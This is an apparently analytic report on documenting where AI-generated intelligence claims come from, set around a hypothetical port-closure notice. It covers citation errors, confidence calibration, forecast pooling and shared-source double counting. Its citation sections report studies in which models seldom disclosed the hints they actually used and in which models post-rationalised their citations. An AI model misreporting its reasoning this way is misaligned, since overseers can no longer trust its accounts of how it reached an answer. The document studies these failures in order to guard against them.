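|---|---|
| Identifier | Input P7, claim 2, version 2 |
| Claim | "From June 10, the port authority will restrict access to all four berths." |
| Original source | Port authority, notice 41, June 3, page 1, second paragraph |
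| Provider | A commercial shipping database, which copied the notice from the authority's website, removed the annex and added map coordinates |
| Saved copy | The database entry as it stood on June 4 at 08:10, with a digital fingerprint |
| First activity | Translation at 08:14 by Translator T, version 3.2; prompt, settings and full output saved |
| Second activity | Summary at 08:15 by Model M, version of May 20; prompt, hidden instructions, settings and full output saved |
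| Passages supplied to Model M | The translated notice and two newspaper stories |
| Passage that supports the claim | First sentence of the second paragraph; software proposed the link and analyst 27 confirmed it |
| Known performance | Translator T confused "restricted" with "closed" in 9 of 200 test notices; its maker does not disclose the training data |
| Human review | At 10:30, analyst 27, who reads the language, compared the claim with the notice and corrected it |
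| Version 1 | "From June 10, the port authority will close all four berths." |
| Later uses | Forecast F3 used version 1; analyst 27 asked for a new run |
| Responsible person | Analyst 27 |
| Handling | The notice is public, the prompts are secret; keep everything for at least a year after publication |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file. If even one letter of the file changes, the code no longer matches, so a reader can tell whether the saved copy is the one the models used.

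The entry about the provider may be the most useful. The database had removed the annex, which might list which ships the restrictions affect, so neither model saw it. The analysts' draft assessment assumed that "restricted" applied to cargo ships. Someone should get the full notice from the port authority before anyone argues about probabilities.

Most readers will never open the record, and they shouldn't have to. The printed endnote could be much shorter:

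> Port authority, notice 41, June 3, p. 1, from a shipping database that omits the annex. AI translated and summarised the notice. An analyst who reads the language corrected this claim against the original. Record P7.2, version 2.

This citation gives the original source first, in line with Directive 206, and includes the two facts most likely to change a reader's mind: the annex is missing, and a person has checked the translation. The model versions can stay in the record for an investigator, who will need them if Translator T turns out to have a fault.

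### Can readers trust the citations that models produce?

In the sample record, a person confirmed the link between the claim and the passage. In practice, models often supply their own citations, which can fail in several ways.

Sometimes the cited work does not exist. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write six literature reviews on mental health topics, and it invented about a fifth of the 176 references. Models that search the web can also cite sources incorrectly. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 links led to an error page.

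Those models are now old, but the problem persisted in 2026, as the faulty legal citations in the Colombian test show. This is the easiest failure to catch. Software can follow every link, look up every document number and compare the titles, and a retrieval system can reject any citation to a document it never fetched.

More often the source exists but doesn't support the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined medical answers from seven language models and compared each statement with the sources cited for it. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported. GPT-4o with web search was among the better models, but about 30% of its individual statements lacked support. A link checker would have passed many of these citations. A person or another model has to read the source and compare it with the claim, and a second model may well misread the source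 in the same way as the first.

A citation can also be correct without reflecting how the model reached its answer. The model may answer from memory and then find a document that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness Is Not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their experiment, up to 57% of the citations were unfaithful in this sense.

Whether that matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If the port notice does announce restrictions, the claim is well supported, however the model produced it. But suppose the model answers "closed" because its training data showed that the port usually closes in June, and then cites the notice. The citation makes the answer look like a response to new information, even though the model would have given the same answer without the notice. This would mislead an analyst who wants to know whether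 the situation has changed.

Asking a model what it relied on is an unreliable way to find out. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases where the models evidently used them. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A model's explanation therefore belongs in the record as another output, but it can't replace the log of what the model received.

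To test whether an answer depends on a cited passage, an analyst can remove the passage and ask the model the question again several times, since answers vary. If the model still gives the same answer, the passage was not necessary for it. However, the model may still have relied on the passage if another one contains the same information. For example, if a newspaper story repeats a cited notice, removing only the notice would not change the answer, even if the model had relied on it. The analyst has to remove both, which requires knowing that one derives from the other.

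Most of these measurements come from 2025, and stronger models probably cite more accurately now. An agency can measure its own system's accuracy by having people check a random sample of its citations. If all 50 citations in a sample support their claims, the true error rate is probably below about 6%. This check is useful and takes about an afternoon, but an assessment with 40 citations could still contain two bad ones.

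### Secrecy, storage and models that change

A complete record can be more sensitive than the claim it supports. The port notice is public, but a prompt about whether the port will close before a certain operation reveals the operation. Under Directive 505, if a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of that data, although staff can apply a different marking where the rules allow. A summary of a public notice might therefore start out as top secret because the model has also been exposed to top secret data.

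One solution is to split the record by sensitivity. Every reader would see the claim, its original source if possible, a description of its quality, and the record's number. Only people with the right clearance could open the prompts and retrieved passages. Other readers would have to trust that somebody had checked that material, as they already do with secret human sources, so the description of quality has to be honest and specific.

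Text records are fairly easy to store. If an agency makes a million model calls a day and each record takes up 100 kilobytes, enough for roughly 15,000 words, the total is about 37 terabytes a year. A couple of large hard drives would hold that, before backups. Images and video take up far more space. For those, the agency can store a fingerprint and a location instead of another copy, but it can't recover a deleted file from its fingerprint. The more serious problem is the time people spend on the records. Software can fill in most of the sample record, but an analyst still has to read the notice in the original.

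A company can update a model without changing its name, and then a stored prompt no longer reproduces the stored answer. Even an unchanged model may answer the same prompt differently the second time. The record therefore has to contain the full output as well as the prompt. Performance figures also have to be rechecked after an update. Version 3.2 of Translator T made 9 errors in 200 notices, and nobody will know whether version 3.3 has the same error rate until someone repeats the test.

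Official policy covers part of this. Under Directive 505, agencies must test their AI for unexpected shifts in performance, continuously or at intervals they choose. They must also give ODNI's chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice of an expected change, but only if it could seriously disrupt another agency's work or degrade a function assigned to the intelligence community. An update that makes a translator slightly worse at harbour terms would not require notice. The White House memorandum goes further on one point, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors, so versions will change often even if every change is approved.

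An agency that can't freeze a model can still notice when it changes. It could keep a few dozen old port notices with translations that people have checked, run the notices through the system every morning, and compare the new translations with the checked ones. If the system starts writing "closed" where it used to write "restricted", the agency can use the stored version numbers and times to find which claims to recheck first.

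## How should confidence in an AI output be stated and carried forward?

The record for the port notice shows where each claim came from, but not how likely the claim is to be true. If an analyst asks the model for that likelihood, it may output "90%", which is hard to use because it could describe any of four things.

| Quantity | Question in the port example | Where a good estimate comes from |
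|---|---|---|
| Source reliability | Does the port authority do what its notices announce? | The authority's past notices |
| Faithfulness | Do the translation and summary match the notice? | Tests on similar documents, or a check against the original |
| Likelihood | Will the port close to cargo ships within 30 days? | All the evidence together |
| Analytic confidence | How solid are the evidence and reasoning behind that likelihood? | The analysts' judgment, with a reason |

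These can differ widely. A model can translate a false notice perfectly, and a true notice about ferries may say little about cargo ships.

### From a 90% source to a 71% judgment

Suppose the port authority carried out 18 of its last 20 announced restrictions, or 90%. Translator T made 9 errors in 200 test notices, so its output is faithful about 95% of the time. The chance that the notice is right and the model reported it correctly is

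0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

or about 86%, before anyone has drawn an inference from it.

This calculation assumes that the new notice resembles the old ones, that translation errors are no more common in false notices than in true ones, and that a mistranslated claim is false. The first assumption is the weakest, since 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%. The other two matter much less here. The chance of avoiding both errors must lie between 85% and 90%, however the errors are related. The two errors could also cancel out, but if they are independent, they occur together in only 0.5% of cases.

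The analysts still have to get from the restriction to a closure. Suppose they put the chance of closure at 80% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, since a strike could also close the port. The likelihood is then

0.855 × 0.80 + 0.145 × 0.20 ≈ 0.71

An easy mistake is to leave out the second term and multiply only 0.855 by 0.80, which gives 68%. This treats a closure as impossible whenever the claim is false. The error is small here but grows as the source becomes less reliable. With a source that is right only 40% of the time, the shortened calculation would give 30% instead of 43%.

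If an analyst who reads the language checks the translation, the probability that it is faithful rises to nearly 100% and the likelihood rises to 74%. The check does not affect the 10% of notices that the authority never carries out.

The multiplication should not include analytic confidence. Poor evidence for a closure isn't evidence that the port will stay open, so multiplying 71% by some number for "low confidence" would make the closure look less likely for no good reason.

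### Do models' stated percentages match their results?

The strongest models' confidence percentages are informative, but some recent models' are misleading. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give an average Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than this baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, at 0.367.

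Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so its confidence must have been higher on the questions it got right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated without this difference, by always stating its average accuracy. An analyst with time to check only ten of a hundred claims could not use such a model's confidence to choose which ten.

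Good calibration on one kind of question doesn't carry over to another. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models estimated their uncertainty better on reasoning tasks than on knowledge-heavy ones. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI forecasts of real events. The best single models had Brier scores of 0.075 to 0.111 on political questions but 0.210 to 0.247 on financial ones, and their calibration was generally worse on the financial questions too. Always forecasting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

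Models are sometimes underconfident on harder questions. One question in *ConfidenceBench* asked for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On questions like this, the better models mostly gave 25% as their confidence but were right considerably more often than that.

Long tasks are a bigger problem. *Last Step Matters* (2026) asked AI agents for their confidence as they worked. Halfway through, it averaged 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. Confidence predicted success poorly until near the end, and was still too high then. Two other ways of asking one of the models produced the same pattern. An agent's early report that its research on the port is going well is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed.

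Further training can make calibration worse or better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human feedback distorted models' probability estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training agents to predict whether their attempts would succeed. Agents already attempt each task several times in this kind of training, so collecting the success rates takes no extra work. The agents' confidence became a reliable early signal of whether they would succeed, which suggests that poor calibration in long tasks is at least partly fixable.

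An organisation that can't retrain a model can still use past results to correct the model's probabilities. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that models' forecasts were overconfident. A small program trained on past outcomes and human forecasts improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, compared with 0.061 for the human forecasters.

### Repeated answers and internal scores

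Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. This detects random variation but misses errors the model makes every time, which were the main kind in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests of numerical estimates. If Translator T always turns the harbour master's word for "restricted" into "closed", all hundred runs of a repeat test will contain the same mistake.

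When a model keeps giving the same answer, comparing it with other models can help. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that in such cases, other models disagreed more when the answer was wrong. But models share many mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right.

Internal scores come from the model's own calculations. The simplest is the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) explains that this describes which text is likely to come next, not which event is likely to happen. In a forecast about a port, for example, a model might give 40% to "closed" and 35% to "shut", but neither number is its probability that the port will close. Even their sum would need testing against real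 outcomes before it could be used as that probability.

Internal scores can still help find errors. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models that was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Stated confidence became considerably more accurate when the models were adjusted so that it followed this signal.

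Users of commercial models often can't see any internal scores. The stated percentage is the easiest signal for them to get, and it is most useful for deciding what to check first. The faithfulness figure in the record should come from tests on similar documents.

### Do models use "likely" as the official scales define it?

Some of the strongest models use likelihood phrases in a way that comes close to one official scale, but American analysts use a different one. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 probabilities, such as a list of numbers near 0.08, and asked them to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4's likelihood phrases were off by an average of 8 percentage points, judged against expert ratings and the scale of the UN's climate panel. The other models,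 most of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points.

"Likely" means 66–100% on the climate panel's scale and 55–80% on Directive 203's. A 60% chance of closure is therefore "likely" in an American assessment but "about as likely as not" in a climate report. A model that has learned the climate panel's scale perfectly would still need the American scale in its instructions to write an American assessment.

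The models did much worse at describing certainty, which is the closest match to analytic confidence. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 out of 1, and no model scored above 0.40. They mostly used mild phrases such as "somewhat certain", much as human analysts seem to default to "moderate". The test was rather harsh, because the probabilities in each set typically lay within about seven points of the average, and often within two, so calling all of these sets "somewhat certain" isn't obviously wrong. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the phrases against the actual spread of the numbers, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

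Models use words like "unlikely" and "possible" in fairly much the same way as people, but to mean somewhat higher probabilities. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 such expressions and compared the answers with averages from older surveys of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher probabilities. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. If a model calls a closure "unlikely", readers may therefore think of a lower probability than the model would give.

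Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's answer differed from the original number by an average of 4.5 points. GPT-5.4 nano's differed by an average of 27, slightly worse than if it had answered 50 every time. In a chain of models, every conversion from number to word and back risks adding an error like this.

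The confidence behind a model's hedging words can also vary with the subject. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured confidence by how consistently 13 models repeated a claim, then checked which hedging words went with each level of confidence. The link was fairly stable within one set of questions but weaker across sets. A "probably" in a summary of shipping news may thus reflect a different level of confidence from a "probably" in a summary of port law, even if the same model wrote both.

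The simplest fix is to ask the model for a percentage, correct it using past results, and have software choose the word from the official table. The word will then match the percentage, though the percentage can still be wrong.

### Pooling five forecasts of 70%

Suppose five models each put the chance of a closure at 70%. Their average is 70%, but if each started at 50% and then found separate evidence, the combined probability should be much higher. A forecast of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so each forecaster's evidence multiplied the even odds by 7/3. Together the five give

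(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

or 98.6%. If all five read the same notice, 70% is right. If their evidence is separate, 98.6% may be right.

Many pooling methods fit one formula, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, tests as a way to combine several runs. For n forecasts p₁ to pₙ, the pooled probability P satisfies

log(P / (1 − P)) = (d / n) × [log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + log(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))]

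With d = 1, this averages the logarithms of the odds, which assumes that the forecasters mostly share their evidence. With d = n, it multiplies the odds, which assumes that their evidence is separate. Values in between assume that the evidence partly overlaps, and they push the average towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. Forecasters call this extremizing.

If the forecasters start from even odds and the errors in their evidence are normally distributed and equally correlated, d should equal the effective number of independent inputs. The table applies this to the five forecasts.

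| Assumption about the five forecasts | d | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Identical evidence | 1 | 70% |
| Errors in the evidence correlate at 0.8 | 1.2 | 73% |
| Errors in the evidence correlate at 0.4 | 1.9 | 84% |
| Separate evidence | 5 | 98.6% |

The system described in *AIA Forecaster* instead combines its forecasts first, then multiplies the log-odds of the result by √3 (about 1.7), which would turn a combined 70% into 81%.

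Averaging the probabilities also assumes shared evidence, but it gives extreme forecasts less weight than averaging the log-odds does. The average of 50% and 99% is 74.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 91%. Averaging the log-odds is better if the 99% forecast is well informed, and worse if it comes from an overconfident model.

Even separate observations don't always justify multiplying odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. An expert who has seen it land heads once should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If five experts have each seen a different toss land heads, the correct chance is 6/7, or 86%, but multiplying their odds gives 97%. That figure is too high because all the tosses depend on the same unknown bias. Forecasts about a port can have this problem too, since ship movements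 and insurance prices may both depend on the same rumour.

The combined forecast should also depend on the initial probability. If the port closes in 70% of such months and all five forecasters know it, five forecasts of 70% contain no new evidence, and the combined forecast stays at 70%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) argues that a pooling method should take this initial probability into account.

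Research on human forecasters supports making an average forecast more extreme when the forecasters share less information. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average of close collaborators' forecasts needs little adjustment, but the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. AI models that read the same documents and learned from similar text are more like close collaborators.

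Yet pushing the average away from 50% helped in *AIA Forecaster*, where the ten forecasts for each question came from the same system. Averaging them lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114, and pushing the average outwards lowered it to 0.108. The second gain doesn't show that the ten runs had separate evidence, because it may have come from correcting the system's tendency to forecast too close to 50%. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, models had the opposite fault. An organisation has to test its own system on past questions to find out which correction it needs.

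Learning a weight for each model from its past forecasts works better than weighting all models equally, if there are enough past forecasts. Peng and colleagues tried 1,121 pairs of models, each weaker than the best model in its group. With learned weights, 28% of the pairs matched or beat the best model, compared with 6% with a simple average. Using more than two or three models added little. But each comparison had at least 1,000 forecasts with known outcomes, about half of which were used to learn the weights. With only a few past port closures to learn from, equal weights are probably safer.

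Adding a less accurate but more independent input also helps in AI forecasting. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions. Leaving out Grok 4, only the third most accurate model, lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two made such similar forecasts. The sample is small, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

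Pooling can also make forecasts worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a forecasting tournament about business ventures in which no combination beat the best single model, and adding the best human to that model made the result worse.

Averaging forecasts works better than asking another model to pick the best one. In *AIA Forecaster*, having a model pick scored 0.119 (lower is better), about the same as picking at random. The model did better when it investigated why the forecasts disagreed, searched for the missing facts, and changed the average only when it was highly confident. This method scored 0.1125 before any adjustment toward 0% or 100%, slightly better than the plain average.

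### Carrying the uncertainty to the final judgment

A procedure for the port assessment could look like this:

1. Write each claim so that events can prove it right or wrong, with a date.
2. Estimate the source's reliability from its record, and the model's faithfulness from tests on similar documents. Keep the two numbers separate.
3. Estimate how likely the closure is if the claim is true and if it is false, and combine all four numbers as above.
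4. Put inputs that share a source into one group, and count each group once. Five forecasts based on the harbour master's notice add nothing to the notice except the models' reasoning about it.
5. Pool the groups, pushing the result outwards only as far as their evidence is separate.
6. Change each estimate within a plausible range and see how far the answer moves.
7. Choose the official word for the likelihood, then state the analytic confidence with its reason in another sentence.
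8. Pass on the numbers and their ranges with the record, so that the next analyst doesn't have to guess what "probably" meant. When the outcome is known, add it to the record.

The sixth step takes a few minutes and is often the most useful. The table shows this step for the notice alone, before anyone has checked the translation.

| Estimate | Best guess | Plausible range | Resulting chance of closure |
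|---|---|---|---|
| The authority does what the notice announces | 90% | 70–97% | 60–75% |
| The AI output matches the notice | 95% | 92–98% | 70–73% |
| The port closes if the claim is true | 80% | 70–90% | 63–80% |
| The port closes if the claim is false | 20% | 10–30% | 70–73% |

The analysts would learn much more from the missing annex than from a better translator, which would hardly change the answer. If the annex limits the restrictions to ferries, the 80% is far too high.

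Changing any one estimate within its range keeps the likelihood within 55–80%, the official range for "likely". If all four estimates were at their lowest or highest at once, the likelihood would be 49% or 87%. That is improbable if the estimates are unrelated, but the possibility is a good reason not to state high confidence.

A bad sentence for the decision-maker would be:

> AI analysis indicates with 95% confidence that the port will close.

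The 95% is the translator's accuracy, but almost any reader would take it for the chance of a closure. The sentence also gives no date, hides the source and doesn't say what the AI did. A better one would be:

> The port will probably (55–80%) close to cargo ships by July 3. This estimate is based mainly on one official notice that AI translated and an analyst checked.

The next sentence can give the confidence level: "We have low confidence in this judgment because we have not seen the notice's annex." The translator's 95% belongs in the record. It no longer applies to this claim, because the analyst has since checked the claim.

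### Is this false precision?

The UK government's objection that a single figure looks too precise clearly applies to 71%, since two of the four numbers behind it are guesses. That is a good reason not to print "71%" in an assessment. Readers may also trust a guess more after it is used in a formula, and an analyst who wants a particular answer can adjust the guesses until the formula produces it.

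But an analyst who leaves out the numbers and writes "likely" after reading the notice is still guessing about the authority's record and what "restricted" means, and colleagues can't challenge those guesses without knowing what they are. If the numbers are written down, someone who knows the port can say that 80% is too high and see immediately how much a lower figure would change the conclusion.

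Rounding a probability does little harm in the final report but can distort later calculations that use it. If 71% is the right probability and the assessment reports the middle of the official range, 67.5%, the expected Brier score gets worse by only about 0.001. But suppose another analyst needs the chance that the port closes and a fuel shortage follows, and puts the chance of a shortage after a closure at 60%. Taking "likely" to mean 55% gives 33%, which is "unlikely" on the American scale, while taking it to mean 80% gives 48%, a "roughly even chance". The original 71% gives 43%. The decision-maker should therefore see a rounded range, and the record should keep the unrounded figure for the next analyst.

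When the only evidence is an anonymous message from a source with no track record, analysts have no basis for even a rough estimate, such as 40% or 70%, of how likely it is to be true. They can still say what would follow if it were true, what would follow if it were false, and which observation would show whether it is true.

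## Can a record of sources reveal that several inputs share one error?

A lineage graph can reveal a shared error if the inputs took it from the same recorded source, because their links lead back to that source. It can't reveal an error that several models learned in training, since no link connects a model's answer to the training text behind it. The analysts therefore need both the graph and separate tests of the models to find out how much evidence six matching answers about the port provide.

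### Walking back from six inputs

Suppose the six inputs are all "yes" and each comes with a complete record of its sources. An analyst or a short program starts at each input and follows the "wasDerivedFrom" links back until there is no earlier source.

| Input | What the model read | Model | Earliest recorded source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Press summary | A news report | M | News report |
| 2. Timeline | A translation of the report | M | News report |
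| 3. Risk score | Input 1 | N | News report |
| 4. Forecast | A website's rewrite of the report | N | News report |
| 5. Traffic analysis | Ship-tracking data | P | Ship-tracking data |
| 6. Labour summary | The dock union's announcements | Q | Dock union |

Inputs 1 to 4 all come from one news report, so they count as one source. Counting them once leaves three origins and lowers the probability of closure from 99.98% to 98.5%.

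The analyst should also mark every model, prompt and retrieved page used for more than one input. A shared model could cause errors in both inputs, but that is no reason to merge them. For example, if Model P had written the labour summary as well as the traffic analysis, a fault in P could affect two of the three origins.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on AI agents with long-term memory, treats two claims as independent only if each has at least one accepted original source and they share none. An input with no recorded source therefore never counts as separate support. The rule is strict, so a forecast based on both the news report and the tracking data would not count as independent of either. Counting origins instead of inputs avoids most of this problem.

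Counting an origin once can also be slightly too harsh, because several readings of one document may contain different mistakes that partly cancel. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, works this out for numerical estimates. If the source's own error has variance σ² and each reading adds an independent error with variance ν², the average of m readings has an error variance of

σ² + ν²/m

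Averaging more readings reduces the reading error but not the error in the source itself. Suppose the news report estimates how long the port will close, and both kinds of error have a standard deviation of two days. One reading then has an error of about 2.8 days. If the reading errors are independent, averaging four readings reduces this to 2.2 days, and no number of readings can reduce it below 2. But copies of one model tend to misread a document in the same way. Bara measured a correlation of 0.72 between a small model's reading errors, and at that level averaging four readings only reduces the error to 2.7 days.

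Ignoring the shared origin does far more damage. Bara had the model read short memos about invented companies and estimate their revenue, then combined the estimates into ranges meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Ranges based on one estimate did so 94% of the time, but ranges based on 32 estimates from the same memo, treated as independent, did so only 26% of the time. Allowing for the shared memo kept the figure at 85% or above, and also allowing for correlated reading errors raised it to 94–95%. When 16 estimates came from 16 memos with separate errors, treating them as independent worked well.

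### Copies without a link

The count of three origins is only as accurate as the recorded links between sources. If the website that rewrote the news report had not credited it, the record would show four origins and the calculated probability would be 99.6%. If the reporter's only source was the dock union, there are two origins and the correct probability is 94.1%.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy in another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out many matching articles. In a smaller sample they examined by type, most of the real copies were wire stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner.

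Text matching caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 versions that three AI models produced by rewording articles. Comparing names, dates and numbers caught 81–91% of the AI rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. A rewrite usually keeps the original's details, while a reporter who covers the same event separately tends to add new ones. However, the comparison caught just 17% of the pairs in which two outlets had worked from the same source, because journalists often add details of their own.

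Wording can also mislead in the other direction. Bara used different-sounding explanations for reports based on one memo and similar-sounding explanations for reports based on separate memos. When software grouped the reports by similarity, the groups mostly reflected the wording. Changing the wording altered the average number of groups by 1.4, while going from one memo to four altered it by only 0.04. The explanations came from templates designed to make the test hard, so ordinary reports may be easier to sort.

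Even a good detector is likely to miss a copy when a claim has many. If it catches 92% of copies and a rumour has ten, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. The missed copy looks like a second source. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, a rule that accepted any claim with two apparent origins let through 57% of the copied lies.

Showing a model one report from each group of copies and letting it judge the claim worked better. In a test that inserted claims into a stream of real articles, this cut the share of copied lies that the small model phi4 accepted from about 60% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. This method doesn't help when sources agree on a false story without copying each other, and neither would a lineage graph.

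### Passing the count on

A model that receives the graph may not use it. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave 12 models sets of neutrally worded web pages about invented facts. The sets came in pairs that differed only in their citations, which led back to one origin in one set and to two in the other. GPT-5.5 presented the claim as established in 4 of the 100 one-origin sets and 93 of the 100 two-origin sets. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 also distinguished clearly between the two kinds of set, but the other nine models did so little or not at all. GPT-4o presented the claim as established every time.

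Labeling each claim with the kind of support it has works better than supplying the citation graph. On 30 weakly sourced claims, GPT-4o mini presented 22 as established when it had the graph, six when it had a list of the original sources, and none when it had the label. In the port case, it would be better to let ordinary software count the original sources and to put "four inputs, one news report" beside the claims. But the label has to be right, because when Jiao and colleagues wrongly labeled weak claims as independently supported, four models accepted the claims in 159 of 164 cases.

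A warning about copies can also make a model reject too many claims. When Metales and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro false claims about invented people in a single report, it accepted 64% of them. When they gave it three copies and a note that these were reprints of one story, it accepted none of the false claims and also rejected all the true ones. The reprints should have counted for as much as a single report.

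Every handoff also has to preserve the source information. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures how often each agent's output keeps the source information that the agent received. Because it measures one step at a time, a high rate at each step can hide how often the information is lost along the whole path. These losses compound as errors in series do, so five steps at 95% each leave about 77% of the paths intact.

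### The same problem in sensor networks

Engineers who combine data from several sensors call this kind of double counting "rumor propagation" or "data incest". *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that the double counting eventually makes beliefs across a network overconfident and wrong.

Imagine two radar stations trying to decide whether a ship has entered a harbour. Both start at even odds, and each station's own data raises them to 4 to 1. Station A sends its result to station B, which correctly combines the two and gets 16 to 1. B then sends this back. If A treats it as new evidence, it gets 4 × 16, or 64 to 1, although there are still only two sets of data. A has to divide by the part that both results contain:

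4 × 16 / 4 = 16

To do this, A must identify what the two results have in common. One solution is a pedigree, a history of every piece of information, which serves much the same purpose as a lineage graph. *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) mentions another solution, arranging the network as a tree so that information can travel between any two stations by only one path. Each station then only has to record what it exchanged with its neighbours. Intelligence agencies would find this arrangement hard to copy because a good report reaches analysts by many routes.

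If nobody knows what the results share, engineers can use covariance intersection, a weighted average that avoids overconfidence whatever the correlation but often discards real evidence. In *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023) call covariance intersection's results often over-conservative and get tighter ones by using what is known about the dependencies. For a single number, such as the length of a closure, the method amounts to using only the most precise estimate. Being equally cautious about the six yeses would mean counting them as one, which gives 80%.

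The 2019 paper also counts a shared model of how the target moves as common information. If all the stations use a model in which ships slow down before entering the harbour, and the ship they are tracking doesn't, they can make the same mistake even though their radar data is separate.

### Errors with no recorded source

AI models can share assumptions in a similar way. Suppose all four models learned from old web pages that this port always closes during labour disputes. The news report, the tracking data and the union's announcements are all ambiguous, and each model uses that assumption to interpret its own material and answers yes. A complete and correct lineage graph would still show three separate origins.

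Bara writes that a graph can establish that one thing came from another, but can't prove that there is no hidden common cause. *GraphEcho* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle repeated evidence, similarly notes that separate document identifiers for scientific papers do not establish that the studies are statistically independent.

Adding the models' training data to the graph would probably not solve this. Even if every developer published a full list, the lists would share huge numbers of web pages and would not show which pages led to a particular answer.

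A hidden shared error has the same effect on the calculation as copying. If there is a 40% chance that the three origins produce one shared answer, the probability of closure is 88%.

| Assumption | Probability of closure | Chance of being wrong | Basis for the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent inputs | 99.98% | 1 in 4,097 | – |
| Three independent origins | 98.5% | 1 in 65 | Lineage graph |
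| Three origins with a 40% chance of shared error | 88% | About 1 in 8 | Tests of the models |

On the American scale, 98.5% is "almost certain" and 88% is "very likely". Analysts who relied on the graph alone would choose the wrong term. Even a 5% chance of shared error would lower the probability to 96.8% and double the chance of being wrong.

### Graded past questions

The 40% was only an assumption. The most direct way to replace it is to give the same models old questions with known outcomes and measure the all-wrong rate β. If each of the three inputs is wrong 20% of the time, and c is the chance that they share one answer, then

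β = 0.2c + 0.008(1 − c)

With c at 40%, β is about 8.5%.

Suppose an agency tries this on 200 questions and all three inputs are wrong on 17 of them. The best estimate of β is 8.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.0% to 13.3%. This interval is calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method, which suits small counts and which Chen also uses. Putting these limits into the formula gives a c of 22% to 65% and a probability of closure between 92% and 84%. So 200 questions leave c very uncertain, but they rule out a 98.5% probability of closure.

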